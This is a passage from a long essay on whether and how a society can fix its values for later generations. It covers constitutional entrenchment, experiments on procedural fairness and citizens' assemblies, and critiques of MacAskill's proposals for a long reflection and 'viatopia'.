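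Some of the protections in Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law impose more than others. Its protection of democracy helps later generations change nearly all other laws, but its protection of the states settles an ordinary political question. Someone who prefers a centralized Germany can campaign for it but can't achieve it by amendment. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution, but lawyers disagree about whether the new one could abandon the protected principles.

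Entrenching only the power to revise would impose less than entrenching a full list of values, but it would still impose something. Mill's Calvinist would object to a power to revise God's law. MacAskill faces the same difficulty on a longer timescale, because keeping the future open may require locking some things in.

The objections to imposing values also support different answers about whether the rules should be easy to change. The drafters may have been wrong, which is a reason to allow revision. But the danger of conflict is a reason for entrenchment, because rivals have less cause to fear losing an election if the winners can't take away their rights.

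### Safeguards and how parties capture them

Designers of constitutions usually look for something between these extremes. A supermajority requirement is the simplest safeguard, but Hungary measured its supermajority in seats, and the electoral system turned about half the votes into two thirds of the seats. Requiring approval by two successive parliaments would have given voters a chance to intervene in 2011. Supermajority requirements can also obstruct the defence of a constitution. Loewenstein notes that after the German election of 1930, any constitutional amendment against the extremist parties needed those parties' votes.

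Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, put the burden on the people who want to keep it. Germany's law against socialists had such a clause, but parliament renewed it four times before letting it lapse in 1890, after 12 years of repression. Sunset clauses are also risky for institutions that protect minorities. If an independent electoral commission needs renewal every five years, a hostile majority can abolish it by not renewing it.

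When power is divided, anyone trying to capture a procedure has to win more than one contest. Chile's drafters controlled an assembly but not the referendum. In Hungary, the president could send bills to the Constitutional Court, but parliament elected both the president and the judges, so a party that controlled parliament for long enough could fill every office meant to check it.

Even an unamendable clause depends on the judges who interpret it. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from serving again and forbade any amendment of that rule. In 2012 its congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. The reconstituted court set the ban aside in 2015, and Hernández, by then president, won a second term in 2017.

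Staggered appointments make courts harder to capture. If 15 judges serve 12-year terms that end at regular intervals, a government needs more than six years to appoint a majority of eight, so it would normally have to win a second election first. This protection fails if the government can add seats or change the retirement age, as Fidesz did. But staggering also delays a government that voters elect to undo a capture. Under such a system, Tisza would have faced a court mostly chosen by Fidesz until well into a second term.

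## Do people accept decisions they dislike when the procedure was fair?

Secure courts and slow amendment rules can help keep a procedure fair, but fairness reduces resistance only if the losers care about it, as many psychologists think they do. According to procedural fairness theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler helped develop, people judge how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. If they think the process was fair, they feel some obligation to accept the result, even if they wanted a different one.

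Suppose a town stops funding its churches. The theory predicts that churchgoers will resist less if the council let them speak, applied the same rules to everyone and treated them politely than if it decided in private. Researchers call these qualities voice, consistency and dignity. This matters to anyone who hopes to influence only the process, because it implies that losers will accept a result that gives them nothing they wanted.

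Much of the evidence for the theory concerns individuals' dealings with officials, such as an application for a building permit, rather than policies that affect everybody. Many studies also show only that people who consider a process fair tend to accept the decision, which could be because people who like a decision think better of the process behind it. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 52 of the 500 articles it surveyed described experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

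### Procedure and outcome in 27 Swedish experiments

To fill this gap, Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments in Sweden. They varied both the procedure and outcome favourability, which is how far a decision matches what a person wanted. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision. For the first, the researchers asked travellers at Gothenburg's central station whether they would support banning religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from local schools. They then told each person that either citizens in a referendum or expert administrators had decided for or against the ban.

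In the other nine experiments, school classes received real money, about $290 each on average, and had to choose between giving it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. The pupils usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, and the class then decided by a procedure the researchers had picked at random. In every experiment, people rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. As a final check, the researchers asked a random sample of Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, then a heated national issue.

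The table gives the results of four of these experiments on a scale from 0 (least willing to accept a decision) to 1 (most willing).

| Participants | Change in procedure | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 adult travellers | Citizens decide instead of experts | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| 240 pupils with real money | The class votes directly instead of through representatives | 0.071 | 0.155 |
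| 210 pupils with real money | The organizers respect the vote instead of forcing a second one | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| 1,001 Swedish adults | Citizens decide instead of the local council | 0.024 | 0.416 |

On a seven-point scale, letting citizens decide moved the travellers' answers by a little over half a point, while getting the outcome they wanted moved them by more than two points. The outcome mattered more than the procedure in all 27 experiments, with an average effect of about 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. Some changes that political theorists care about, such as having a calm rather than spiteful debate beforehand, made no clear difference even to how fair people thought the process was.

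Losers also judged the same procedure less fair than winners did. Among the travellers, letting citizens decide raised the fairness rating by 0.285, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.196, even though winners and losers had read about the same vote. Winning improved people's opinion of the process in 25 of the 27 experiments.

This helps explain why earlier researchers thought procedures had so much influence. Acceptance was 0.378 higher at the top of the fairness scale than at the bottom, which seems to support Tyler's theory strongly. But the referendum raised fairness ratings by only 0.285, which increased acceptance by 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108. A small effect in the other direction reduces the referendum's total effect to 0.097. Winning also raised fairness ratings, by 0.196, which increased acceptance by 0.196 × 0.378, or about 0.074. It added a further 0.323 that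 was unrelated to perceived fairness. A government that sees a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance may therefore expect too much from changing its procedures, since part of what people call fairness is pleasure at having won.

The outcome mattered less when the decision was real. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by about 0.39 on average in the imaginary decisions, but by only about 0.21 in the school classes. Losing may have been easier to accept in the classes because the classmates knew one another and would stay together, or because nobody had much to lose. The procedure's average effect was small in both settings.

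These experiments mostly compared procedures that people in a democracy already regard as normal. They suggest that a reasonably fair government gains little by switching between such procedures, but not that people would accept a dictator's orders just as readily. In the school classes, procedure had the largest effect when organizers interfered to help the side that had lost the first vote. People may care more about obvious cheating than about the difference between two honest methods.

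Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017) also supports the main finding. In its two survey experiments with the general public, people found a decision much more acceptable if it went their way. Having influence over the decision generally made no difference.

### Does advice from ordinary citizens help?

Reformers often propose to make difficult decisions more acceptable by consulting a mini-public, such as a citizens' assembly. A mini-public is a small body of citizens, usually chosen by lot, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. People on the losing side might accept a decision more readily if people like themselves had considered it carefully.

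In *Scaling Up?* (2022), Germann, Marien and Muradova tested this in Ireland, where most voters have heard of citizens' assemblies. They asked 1,309 adults whether they supported the state paying every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then described to each person an imaginary decision that went against that person's view. Either parliament or voters in a referendum made the decision. In two thirds of the cases, a citizens' assembly had first given advice, which the decision either followed or overrode. The table shows how each feature changed people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

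| Feature of the process | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly gave advice and the decision followed it | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly gave advice and the decision overrode it | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The change of 0.14 is too small to distinguish from no effect. Everyone in the experiment lost, so the assembly had disagreed with respondents when its advice was followed and agreed with them when it was overruled. People accepted defeat more readily when a group of ordinary citizens had also disagreed with them. This does not appear to be because the assembly changed their minds about basic income, since Germann and colleagues found that people were equally likely to change their minds in every version.

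People who disliked the decision were no less accepting of it when the assembly was overruled than when none had been consulted. But the respondents read about a single case. France's government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. Nobody has yet tested how people respond when governments repeatedly ignore such advice.

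The effect of the Irish referendum is about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1, close to the first Swedish result and well above the 0.024 in the experiment on begging. A gain of that size could still matter, because resistance usually comes from the people who are most opposed. The Irish effect was 45% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve and the least accepting 10% of losers are ready to resist, raising everyone's acceptance by that much would leave only about 4% below the same threshold.

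This calculation assumes that the angriest losers respond to procedures as much as everyone else, but they may not. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, whose work Esaiasson and colleagues discuss, argue that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little about whether the process was fair. In Ireland, people with strong opinions about basic income responded about as much as people with weak ones. But those opinions may not have been moral convictions, which are usually involved in disputes over which values to live by. The benefits of consulting an assembly also appeared among people with little trust in politicians, while the assembly made no difference among people with high trust.

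### Legitimate but not accepted

People can think that an authority had the right to make a decision and still refuse to obey it. A pacifist may agree that parliament was entitled to introduce conscription but still go to prison rather than serve. Some researchers who study mini-publics ask people whether a process was legitimate, while others ask whether they accept its result, and the answers to the two questions can differ.

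In *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, Graham (2026) used an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues to compare citizens' assemblies with advice from experts, public meetings, written consultations, opinion polls and interest groups. Assemblies raised the perceived legitimacy of a decision, but experts and written consultations raised it more, and only polling lowered it. Advice improved the perceived legitimacy of decisions by parliament but not of referendums, which people already considered more legitimate. Advice most improved the losers' view of the process, but it did not make them more willing to accept the outcome.

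If that is right, consulting people may do more to answer the objection that imposing values is disrespectful than the objection that it provokes resistance. Losers notice that they were consulted, but they still don't want the policy. The Irish results are more encouraging, because acceptance rose when the decision followed the assembly's advice, though it rose less than perceived fairness did.

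Even the gain in legitimacy is easily lost. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,308 people in which small biases in an assembly's membership substantially reduced this gain and larger ones removed it. Real assemblies usually have some such bias, as Luxembourg's climate assembly did.

That assembly also provides evidence from a real political dispute. It recommended 56 measures. *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,777 residents about five of the more ambitious measures, including lower speed limits and higher taxes on fossil fuels. Respondents rated how far they agreed with each proposal and how acceptable it would be for the government to carry it out. Each extra point of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with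 an extra 0.88 points of acceptance. Respondents' opinion of citizens' assemblies as a procedure had no clear effect on acceptance overall.

Among people who disliked the proposals, those who thought well of citizens' assemblies were more willing to see the measures carried out, as Tyler's theory predicts. But this was a survey, not an experiment, so people who like assemblies may have been more willing for some other reason. Paulis and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for people's views on climate change and politics, and by using opinions of assemblies from an earlier round of the survey.

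Their way of separating winners from losers is also rough. They counted anyone with at least average agreement as a winner, but the average was only a little over 4 out of 10, so some of the "winners" mildly disliked the proposals. And the assembly does not seem to have persuaded many people to accept measures they disagreed with. For each of the five proposals, the average acceptance score was slightly lower than the average agreement score.

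### Participants and onlookers

People who take part in a deliberative assembly generally think well of it, even when they lose. In June 2023, about 100 residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, spent a weekend discussing and voting on four possible changes to local elections. Blais, Daoust and colleagues, in *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* (2025), compared participants by how often they had been in the minority. Forty-two had never lost, 38 had lost once, 14 twice and 7 three times. Only two people were dissatisfied with how the assembly had gone, and each had lost one vote. Of the seven who lost three times, four were very satisfied.

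The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* goes further than this evidence allows. Blais and colleagues asked participants whether they were satisfied with how the weekend assembly was run, and someone could be satisfied with that and still oppose compulsory voting. The participants also had little reason to resist the outcome, because their votes bound nobody and people don't feel strongly about the issues. The researchers had to advertise for volunteers on social media after too few people answered 4,000 letters, so people who dislike such events probably didn't take part.

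Somewhat stronger evidence comes from earlier assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. In those assemblies, more than 80% of the members on the losing side were satisfied with the decision itself. But the members had worked together for months and had grown attached to the assembly, and few citizens can form that kind of bond with their government.

In Honduras, the political scientist Eric Kramon combined real deliberation with an experiment on how people judge it. People who had never deliberated considered the process less legitimate than the existing way of making decisions. Taking part substantially raised people's opinion of the process, even among those who disagreed with the resulting policy. Kramon thinks this happened because participants found the process fair and gained confidence in other citizens' ability to deliberate.

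Most people will never have that experience. If a country with five million adults held a new 100-member assembly every week, it would need more than 900 years to give everyone a turn. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that those who did not take part should not blindly defer to those who did. An onlooker has not heard the evidence or the discussion, and may have no reason to think the same arguments would have persuaded her.

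Telling onlookers how carefully a process was designed seems to help only a little. In *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) gave 2,992 people in Finland different information about a real citizens' jury on climate policy. Learning who organized the jury, how its members were chosen or how they consulted experts did not raise overall trust, although some of these details helped among critics of ambitious climate policy. Reading the jury's recommendations and reasons did raise trust, which suggests that onlookers respond better to arguments than to assurances that the procedure was sound.

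In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil found that voters in three American states were on average uncertain about mini-publics or inclined to distrust them. According to Himmelroos and colleagues, telling these voters that a panel had heard advocates on both sides made them see the panel as less legitimate. Organizers usually mention balance to reassure people, but a voter who is convinced that one side is wrong may see no reason to give it equal time.

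Onlookers' views also depend on where they live. Kramon (2025), in *Are Democratic Innovations Legitimate to the Broader Public?*, reports that Ghanaians preferred processes in which citizens deliberate with members of the political elite. They considered them fairer, more democratic and more likely to ease tension between parties. Kramon suggests that such processes fit Ghanaians' understanding of how leaders should answer to the public. As in Graham's experiment, the gains in legitimacy were larger among people who did not favour the outcome.

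### Would people let a process overrule them on abortion?

These studies all concern fairly ordinary policies. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, asked about deeper moral disagreements to find out whether people would support aligning AI with a process for resolving them instead of with particular moral beliefs. They surveyed a non-representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on the survey's moral questions in the next ten years.

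The researchers then described seven ways of settling moral questions, including democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking for a long time, and asking friends and family. Respondents rated whether each would produce good social policy, first without further details and then for a future society whose members are well educated, well meaning and cleverer than anyone alive today. Finally, they imagined that the process in this society had reached a conclusion opposite to their own, first in general and then on abortion.

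Support rose for the ideal society and fell when the process contradicted the respondent's view, most of all on abortion. Even then, people on average favoured six of the seven methods, all except friends and family. This is the most encouraging evidence that people who disagree about values can agree on a way to settle their disagreements.

In the same survey, most people expected each process to move society somewhat closer to their own current view. Opponents and supporters of abortion can't both be right about that, and some of their support for the process may come from confidence that they will win. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that people who expected a method to favour them liked it more, but the correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in support.

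Someone who expects to win and then loses may also conclude that the process went wrong. The Swedish losers rated an ordinary vote as less fair than the winners did, even though they had not spent years expecting it to prove them right. Respondents who imagined an unwelcome result on abortion had also been told to assume that everyone involved was wise and sincere, which losers in a real dispute would be quick to question.

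In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to weaken the result. Rewording the answers made little difference, but support fell when they described the decision-makers as holding political or moral views that the respondent opposed, and when they reminded respondents that decision-makers have flaws. Support fell much further when they replaced the human decision-makers with AIs, even though they described the AIs as equally clever and well intentioned. People's approval of a process depends partly on who runs it.

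The survey questions also concerned whether a process would produce good policy, not whether people would obey a law they considered gravely wrong. An opponent of abortion might say that debate between experts makes good policy and still block the entrance to a clinic. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, as Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledge.

### From one decision to many generations

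Most of this evidence comes from rich democracies, and nearly all of it concerns a single decision. Researchers asked people for their reactions within minutes or, in Luxembourg, within a few months, so none of these studies could have detected delayed resistance like the resistance Fouka found to bans on German in American schools.

Repeated losses may also be harder to accept than a single loss. The 100 members of the smaller faith in the divided town might accept the first budget that favours the majority, but not the twentieth. The closest evidence comes from the seven people in Longueuil who lost three votes in a weekend, but they had nothing at stake. The losers in all these experiments could also expect another chance. Ireland could introduce a basic income after the next election, and a Swedish town could repeal a ban on begging. Schmitt thought this expectation gave losers their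 reason to obey. If he was right, people would be less willing to accept a decision that fixed a society's values permanently, even if the procedure was the same.

Fair procedures may also build trust in authorities over the long term, as Esaiasson and colleagues allow, though their own tests were of whether people accept particular decisions. A person who loses this year may comply because the same institutions have treated her fairly for decades. A one-off experiment would miss most of that benefit, since participants bring the same accumulated trust to whichever procedure they read about. The short-term results count against the claim that a fair process is enough to make losers accept a decision, but they don't measure how much resistance a long record of fairness prevents.

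People born after a decision are onlookers who could not have been given a voice in it, and they will know the procedure only from what others tell them. They may come to like the result simply because they grew up with it, in which case they would not resist even if the procedure had been unfair. If they dislike it, the evidence from living onlookers suggests that hearing how carefully their ancestors deliberated will do little to reconcile them to it. They would have more reason to cooperate if they could reopen the question themselves.

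## Does keeping the future open avoid imposing values?

Some philosophers want later generations to be able to reopen almost any question about how to live. They would leave the final form of society undecided but would have to settle some of the conditions under which people look for it. The idea has taken three main forms since 2018, and MacAskill has defended all of them.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

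The long reflection is a proposed long, safe period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with the philosopher Toby Ord's description of it from *The Precipice* (2020). Once humanity is safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, Ord wrote, people can take their time to consider which future would best fulfil their potential. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, raised the possibility of waiting tens of thousands of years before deciding whether to spread to the stars (research agenda excerpted in MichaelA, *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). When MacAskill introduced the idea in 2018, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, as Stefan Torges recalls in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, 2026).

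Keeping the future open is meant to avoid moral mistakes on an enormous scale. If people had settled other planets a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Disagreements that philosophers haven't resolved could matter as much. Suppose people could create a billion minds with barely happy lives, each at a welfare level of 1. Totalists, who add up everyone's welfare, would count that as a gain of a billion. Philosophers who count only how far each life is above or below a critical level, say 5, would count it as a loss of four billion.

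In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described a society that might be good at moral reflection. It would be open-minded and "morally exploratory". People could speak freely, try out different political systems and move fairly easily between countries, and their moves would give some evidence about where life was better. International rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. MacAskill denied that a society is better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy, and he wanted moral views to spread through reason, reflection and empathy.

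A long reflection is only one possible form of viatopia, a term MacAskill explained in a January 2026 essay for Forethought. He uses it for any transitional society that is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, while "protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopians will struggle once superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) creates many large problems at once. They would have no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought.

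Cave's *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) defends a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope, because people who expect AI to transform society have to decide which transformations they want. MacAskill answered in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses risks making errors permanent before anyone can see them. But he doesn't propose simply standing back, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* pairs measures to keep options open with measures to steer society's course, such as better governance of superintelligence.

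### Taking lock-in off the table

MacAskill gave two reasons in the 2022 book for openly ruling out any lock-in of values. Doing so would prevent anyone's flawed values from becoming permanent and remove the pressure to lock in one's own values before a rival did. Without that pressure, countries would have less reason to neglect safety precautions or use military force to stay ahead.

A simple example shows how the second reason works. Two powers could each use AI to lock in their own values. Each gives a future under its own values a score of 100, a future under its rival's a 0, and an open future a 60. Racing costs 10, because it is dangerous. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one does, it wins nine times out of ten. Each power can then expect the following:

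| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 80 | 40 |

Each power does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 40, although both would prefer 60. A promise to hold back won't help, because each would gain by breaking it. But if some arrangement made lock-in impossible, a power that raced would lose 10 and gain nothing, so neither would have a reason to start. This is a good answer to the complaint about conflict, because the two powers wouldn't have to agree about anything else.

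Whether keeping the future open avoids imposing values depends on how the powers see an open future. Suppose one of them is a religious movement that expects an open future to mean endless tolerance for unbelief. It values that future at 20 and a race at 40, so it would rather risk the race. An arrangement that prevents the race would protect everyone else from the movement, but the movement would experience it as a defeat.

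MacAskill's second-best option also makes the assurance harder to believe. He wrote that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory values over narrow ones. A rival may conclude from this that the advocates of an open future would lock in their own values if they thought the alternative was worse.

### Primary goods for a whole society

MacAskill's list of what viatopia might include has two parts. He based one on Rawls's primary goods, which he describes as things rational people want whatever else they want. Rawls's list included liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect, along with natural goods such as health and intelligence. Rawls reasoned that people who don't know their own aims would still prefer more of these goods to less, since nobody has to accept a larger share than they want.

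The philosopher Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that these goods suit some conceptions of the good better than others. Nagel made his related objection to the original position in the same year. As Rawls said, someone who wants to live simply can refuse extra income. But someone who wants a whole community to live simply needs the neighbours to cooperate, as does the villager who wants everyone to keep the same Sabbath.

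Rawls eventually conceded part of this. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he explained that primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens, so the list depends on a moral ideal of the person as well as on facts about psychology. MacAskill's description is closer to the one Rawls gave up. He could make a similar revision and say that his list contains whatever a society needs to stay able to change its mind. That would be clearer, but it would also show who had reason to object.

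Extending the idea of primary goods from persons to societies creates a further difficulty. MacAskill suggests five "societal primary goods": material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and similar conflicts, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. A person can decline a share of income but can't decline to live in a rich and technologically advanced society if that is the only kind there is.

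The Amish, for example, might object to abundance and technology. Viatopia could leave them alone on their farms, as the United States mostly does. But rich neighbours make land more expensive and give young people more reasons to leave, so a community that limits technology would find it harder to survive. Some people also think certain technologies, such as those for choosing children's traits, are wrong to use at all, and would prefer that nobody developed them.

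Fewer people would object to avoiding war, although those living under occupation may not want a peace that leaves the occupier in place. Trade is more contentious. A country that wants to grow its own food and keep its villages may not think the gains from trade are worth giving those up, and its policy costs more as goods become cheaper elsewhere.

Low catastrophic risk is the hardest to reject, because almost every conception of the good needs people alive to pursue it. A long reflection also needs it more than most projects do. With a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, humanity has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years. Cutting the annual risk to 0.01% raises that to about 90%, and a 10,000-year reflection would need an annual risk of 0.001% for the same chance. People could reasonably disagree about what they would accept to achieve this. If governments could reach such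 levels only by monitoring everyone who owned a laboratory, and later everyone who owned a powerful computer, some people would rather accept more risk.

### Who could reject the conditions for steering?

The other part of MacAskill's list covers conditions that help a society steer itself towards good futures. One is preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures remain possible. Mill's Calvinist would see no value in keeping disobedience to God possible. People with more ordinary views also want to close some options permanently. An opponent of slavery, for example, may want a ban that nobody can ever repeal. MacAskill presumably doesn't want to keep slavery possible either, but then someone has to decide which futures are worth keeping.

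Options can also exclude one another. A country that leaves a valley wild keeps the option of damming it later, but the people who would have farmed with the water lose the chance to. No society can preserve every option, so preserving "a wide variety" requires a way to measure variety, and people with different values would choose different measures.

MacAskill would also cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. A nun can leave the ability unused, but if her school successfully gave her the motivation, it changed what she cares about. A viatopian government that only offered courses in moral philosophy would impose little on the parents in *Mozert*, but if it tried to make every child curious about other values, it would be doing what those parents had sued to prevent.

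Another condition is that society structure its deliberations so that better arguments win over time. Commenters on the essay objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A reader replying to Forethought's newsletter thought the word "we" hid this problem, since even enlightened people can't seem to agree on anything important. If voters decide which arguments are better, the standard is popularity. If experts decide, someone has to choose the experts. If everyone waits to see which ideas last, the winners may simply be the ideas that spread most easily.

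A defender could make the condition less ambitious by asking a society only to remove some well-known causes of bad arguments, rather than to identify good ones. It could punish officials who lie, or make researchers publish their evidence. People who disagree about abortion can agree that nobody should bribe the judges. Fewer people would object to this version, and those who did would mainly be people who think argument is the wrong way to settle the question because they believe scripture or tradition already answers it.

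MacAskill's list also includes ways of making decisions that help people realize what they value as fully as possible. Perfectionists will object that some people value worthless things. The condition is also hard to apply when nobody values anything worthless, because people's values can still conflict. If one group wants everyone to keep the Sabbath and another wants to be free to ignore it, no process can fully realize what both value.

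MacAskill calls the list provisional. The conditions that would attract the fewest objections, such as avoiding war and catastrophe, also do the least to help people discover better values. Reflection and deliberation help much more, but they give devout and traditional people the most to object to.

### The lock-in paradox

The last item on the list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the other arrangements. MacAskill had already described the difficulty with this in *What We Owe the Future* as the lock-in paradox, in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. If they entrenched nothing, he thought, cultural evolution would determine which values prevailed, and the ideologies that produced the strongest armies could suppress the rest.

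Germany's Basic Law entrenches democracy for similar reasons, but a German who dislikes it can move to another country. A worldwide arrangement would leave dissenters nowhere to go. It would also have to be harder to overturn than a national constitution, because a single failure could be permanent.

The paradox is worse when people want the open period to end. MacAskill thinks of viatopia as a temporary stage, so people must eventually be able to choose what follows it. Suppose 60% of humanity is convinced it has found the best way to live and wants to commit to it permanently. If a majority can decide, the other 40% and all their descendants will live under values they reject, and the open period will only have delayed the imposition. If the decision requires 95%, just over 5% can keep everyone else waiting indefinitely, including people who believe every year of delay is a terrible waste.

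One reader who replied to Forethought proposed avoiding this choice by never ending the open period. Society would keep every answer provisional, even after eons, in case its grand vision turned out to be narrow. That would prevent the 60% from imposing their view permanently. It would also lock in openness, so people who think a good life requires a lasting collective commitment could never make one.

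The paradox doesn't make every kind of entrenchment equally bad, since protecting elections for ever imposes less than establishing a church for ever. But viatopia does lock something in, and MacAskill doesn't claim otherwise.

### Who authorised this?

Schliesser (2023) argues in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that MacAskill and his movement act as partial legislators for humanity, although neither living nor future people authorized them to. Schliesser accepts that MacAskill means well and that MacAskill's proposals are legal. Schliesser is trying to explain why longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, provoke so much hostility.

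Schliesser bases his explanation on conscience. He takes from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas the idea that people care less about choosing their own ends than about avoiding complicity in ends they find repugnant. A person whose conscience forbids human enhancement, for instance, may feel indignant at a movement that calls it progress, and Schliesser expects indignation to lead to political resistance. MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the campaign against slavery by Quakers such as Benjamin Lay, who appealed to conscience, but Schliesser doesn't think the word "conscience" appears in MacAskill's book.

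He also distinguishes two attitudes to disagreement. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values so that nobody locks in the wrong ones too early. Someone who accepts deep moral pluralism will also tolerate closed-minded people and people who want to take no moral risks, even if they never contribute to the search for better values. If the participants in that search became confident that they had succeeded, MacAskill's attitude, unlike the pluralist's, would give them no further reason to preserve other values.

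MacAskill could answer that viatopia has room for closed-minded communities as long as they don't try to rule everyone else. That would satisfy much of Schliesser's demand for tolerance, but it is less clear that it would prevent indignation, because these communities would know that their neighbours saw them as something to reflect on. Rawls called self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good", and MacAskill's version of the list of primary goods includes nothing like it.

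A defender can reply to the objection about authority that nobody authorised the alternatives either. If philosophers say nothing, companies and governments will shape the future for their own reasons, and future people won't have consented to that. Lack of consent applies to every course of action, so it can't be a decisive objection to steering. But some courses of action involve asking more people than others. A book that tries to persuade its readers imposes nothing, so Schliesser's complaint is weak against MacAskill as an author, though it is stronger against anyone who puts the programme into effect.

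MacAskill has suggested involving more people through a global convention. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he imagines the country leading in AI inviting representatives from every country to spend one month writing a constitution for a world with human-level AI. They would decide, for example, who gets the resources of space and which rights AIs have. His later essays include one on a global convention and another, with Rose Hadshar, on world government. A convention would give living people some say through their governments, although many governments don't represent their citizens. It would give no say to people who haven't been born, and the host would know that it needed the other delegates less than they needed it.

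### Does waiting require a powerful regime?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) that the long reflection would need a world government. When millions of families decide to have fewer children or move to a city, no one chooses the combined effect, but after a few decades it may be far too hard to reverse. Such changes happen all the time, so a regime trying to prevent them for centuries would have to control much more of people's lives than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

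Hanson also worries that people living under this regime would get used to a static world of debate and might come to think of it as ideal. Their values would then have changed before they had reached any conclusions about them. If ending the period of reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that wanted it to continue could keep it going for ever.

Defenders of a long reflection can reply that it needs to forbid very little. It could let people move, marry, trade and invent as they liked, and prohibit only acts that nobody could undo even in principle, such as sending out spacecraft that copy themselves and claim other star systems. This would avoid most of the regime that Hanson describes. But it is hard to decide which acts are irreversible, since with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything except extinction. Whoever made that decision would have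 a great deal of power, and even a narrow ban on leaving the solar system would need enforcement everywhere.

Even a mild regime would make heavy demands if it lasted. A reflection of ten thousand years would span about 400 generations. People born partway through would not have agreed to start it and would not live to see its result. If some of them wanted to settle another star, they would be told, as their great-grandparents had been, that humanity wasn't ready.

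Hanson returned to the subject in 2022 in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book. MacAskill had suggested international limits on the size of a country's population. Hanson replied that an authority strong enough to restrain competition between nations could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent, and that MacAskill had not considered this risk. Hanson suspects that many people who want to regulate competition really want to protect current values from losing.

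Hanson is right about the danger, but he also doubts that long-lived rulers would keep the same values. He observes that firms, cities and nations can last a very long time while their values change. A world government's values might drift too, and the reflection might not last for ever. The two views are consistent if competition makes long-lived organisations change, because a world government would have no competitors. The number of independent powers would then matter more than the strength of any one of them.

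*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests beginning with shorter commitments. MacAskill thinks a country leading in AI could probably pause development for a month without losing its lead. After that month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and then several more. The convention could likewise adopt a constitution for only a year and then renegotiate it. People would decide how long to reflect as they went along, with better information and AI advice than anyone has now.

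In the same post, MacAskill describes how a dictatorship could grow the same way. Leaders who can stay in power for 10 years use the time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At the start, outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart, because in both cases a few powerful people decide they need a little more time. An expiry date is little protection if the people in power keep renewing the measure, as Germany's parliament did with its law against socialists. It would help if the people who benefited from an extension did not vote on it, but during a one-month pause in an AI race, they may be the only people in a position to decide.

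### What would shape the conclusions?

Even if a long, peaceful reflection does take place, some critics fear that peace and stability would make people worse at thinking. War and commerce are harsh, but people suffer in them for misunderstanding the world, whereas a philosopher can hold a foolish theory for life. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they might use moral arguments to do so. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* added that any step in an argument may be wrong. If each step has a 90% chance of being sound, a ten-step argument has about a 35% chance of being sound throughout, so people need to check their reasoning against experience.

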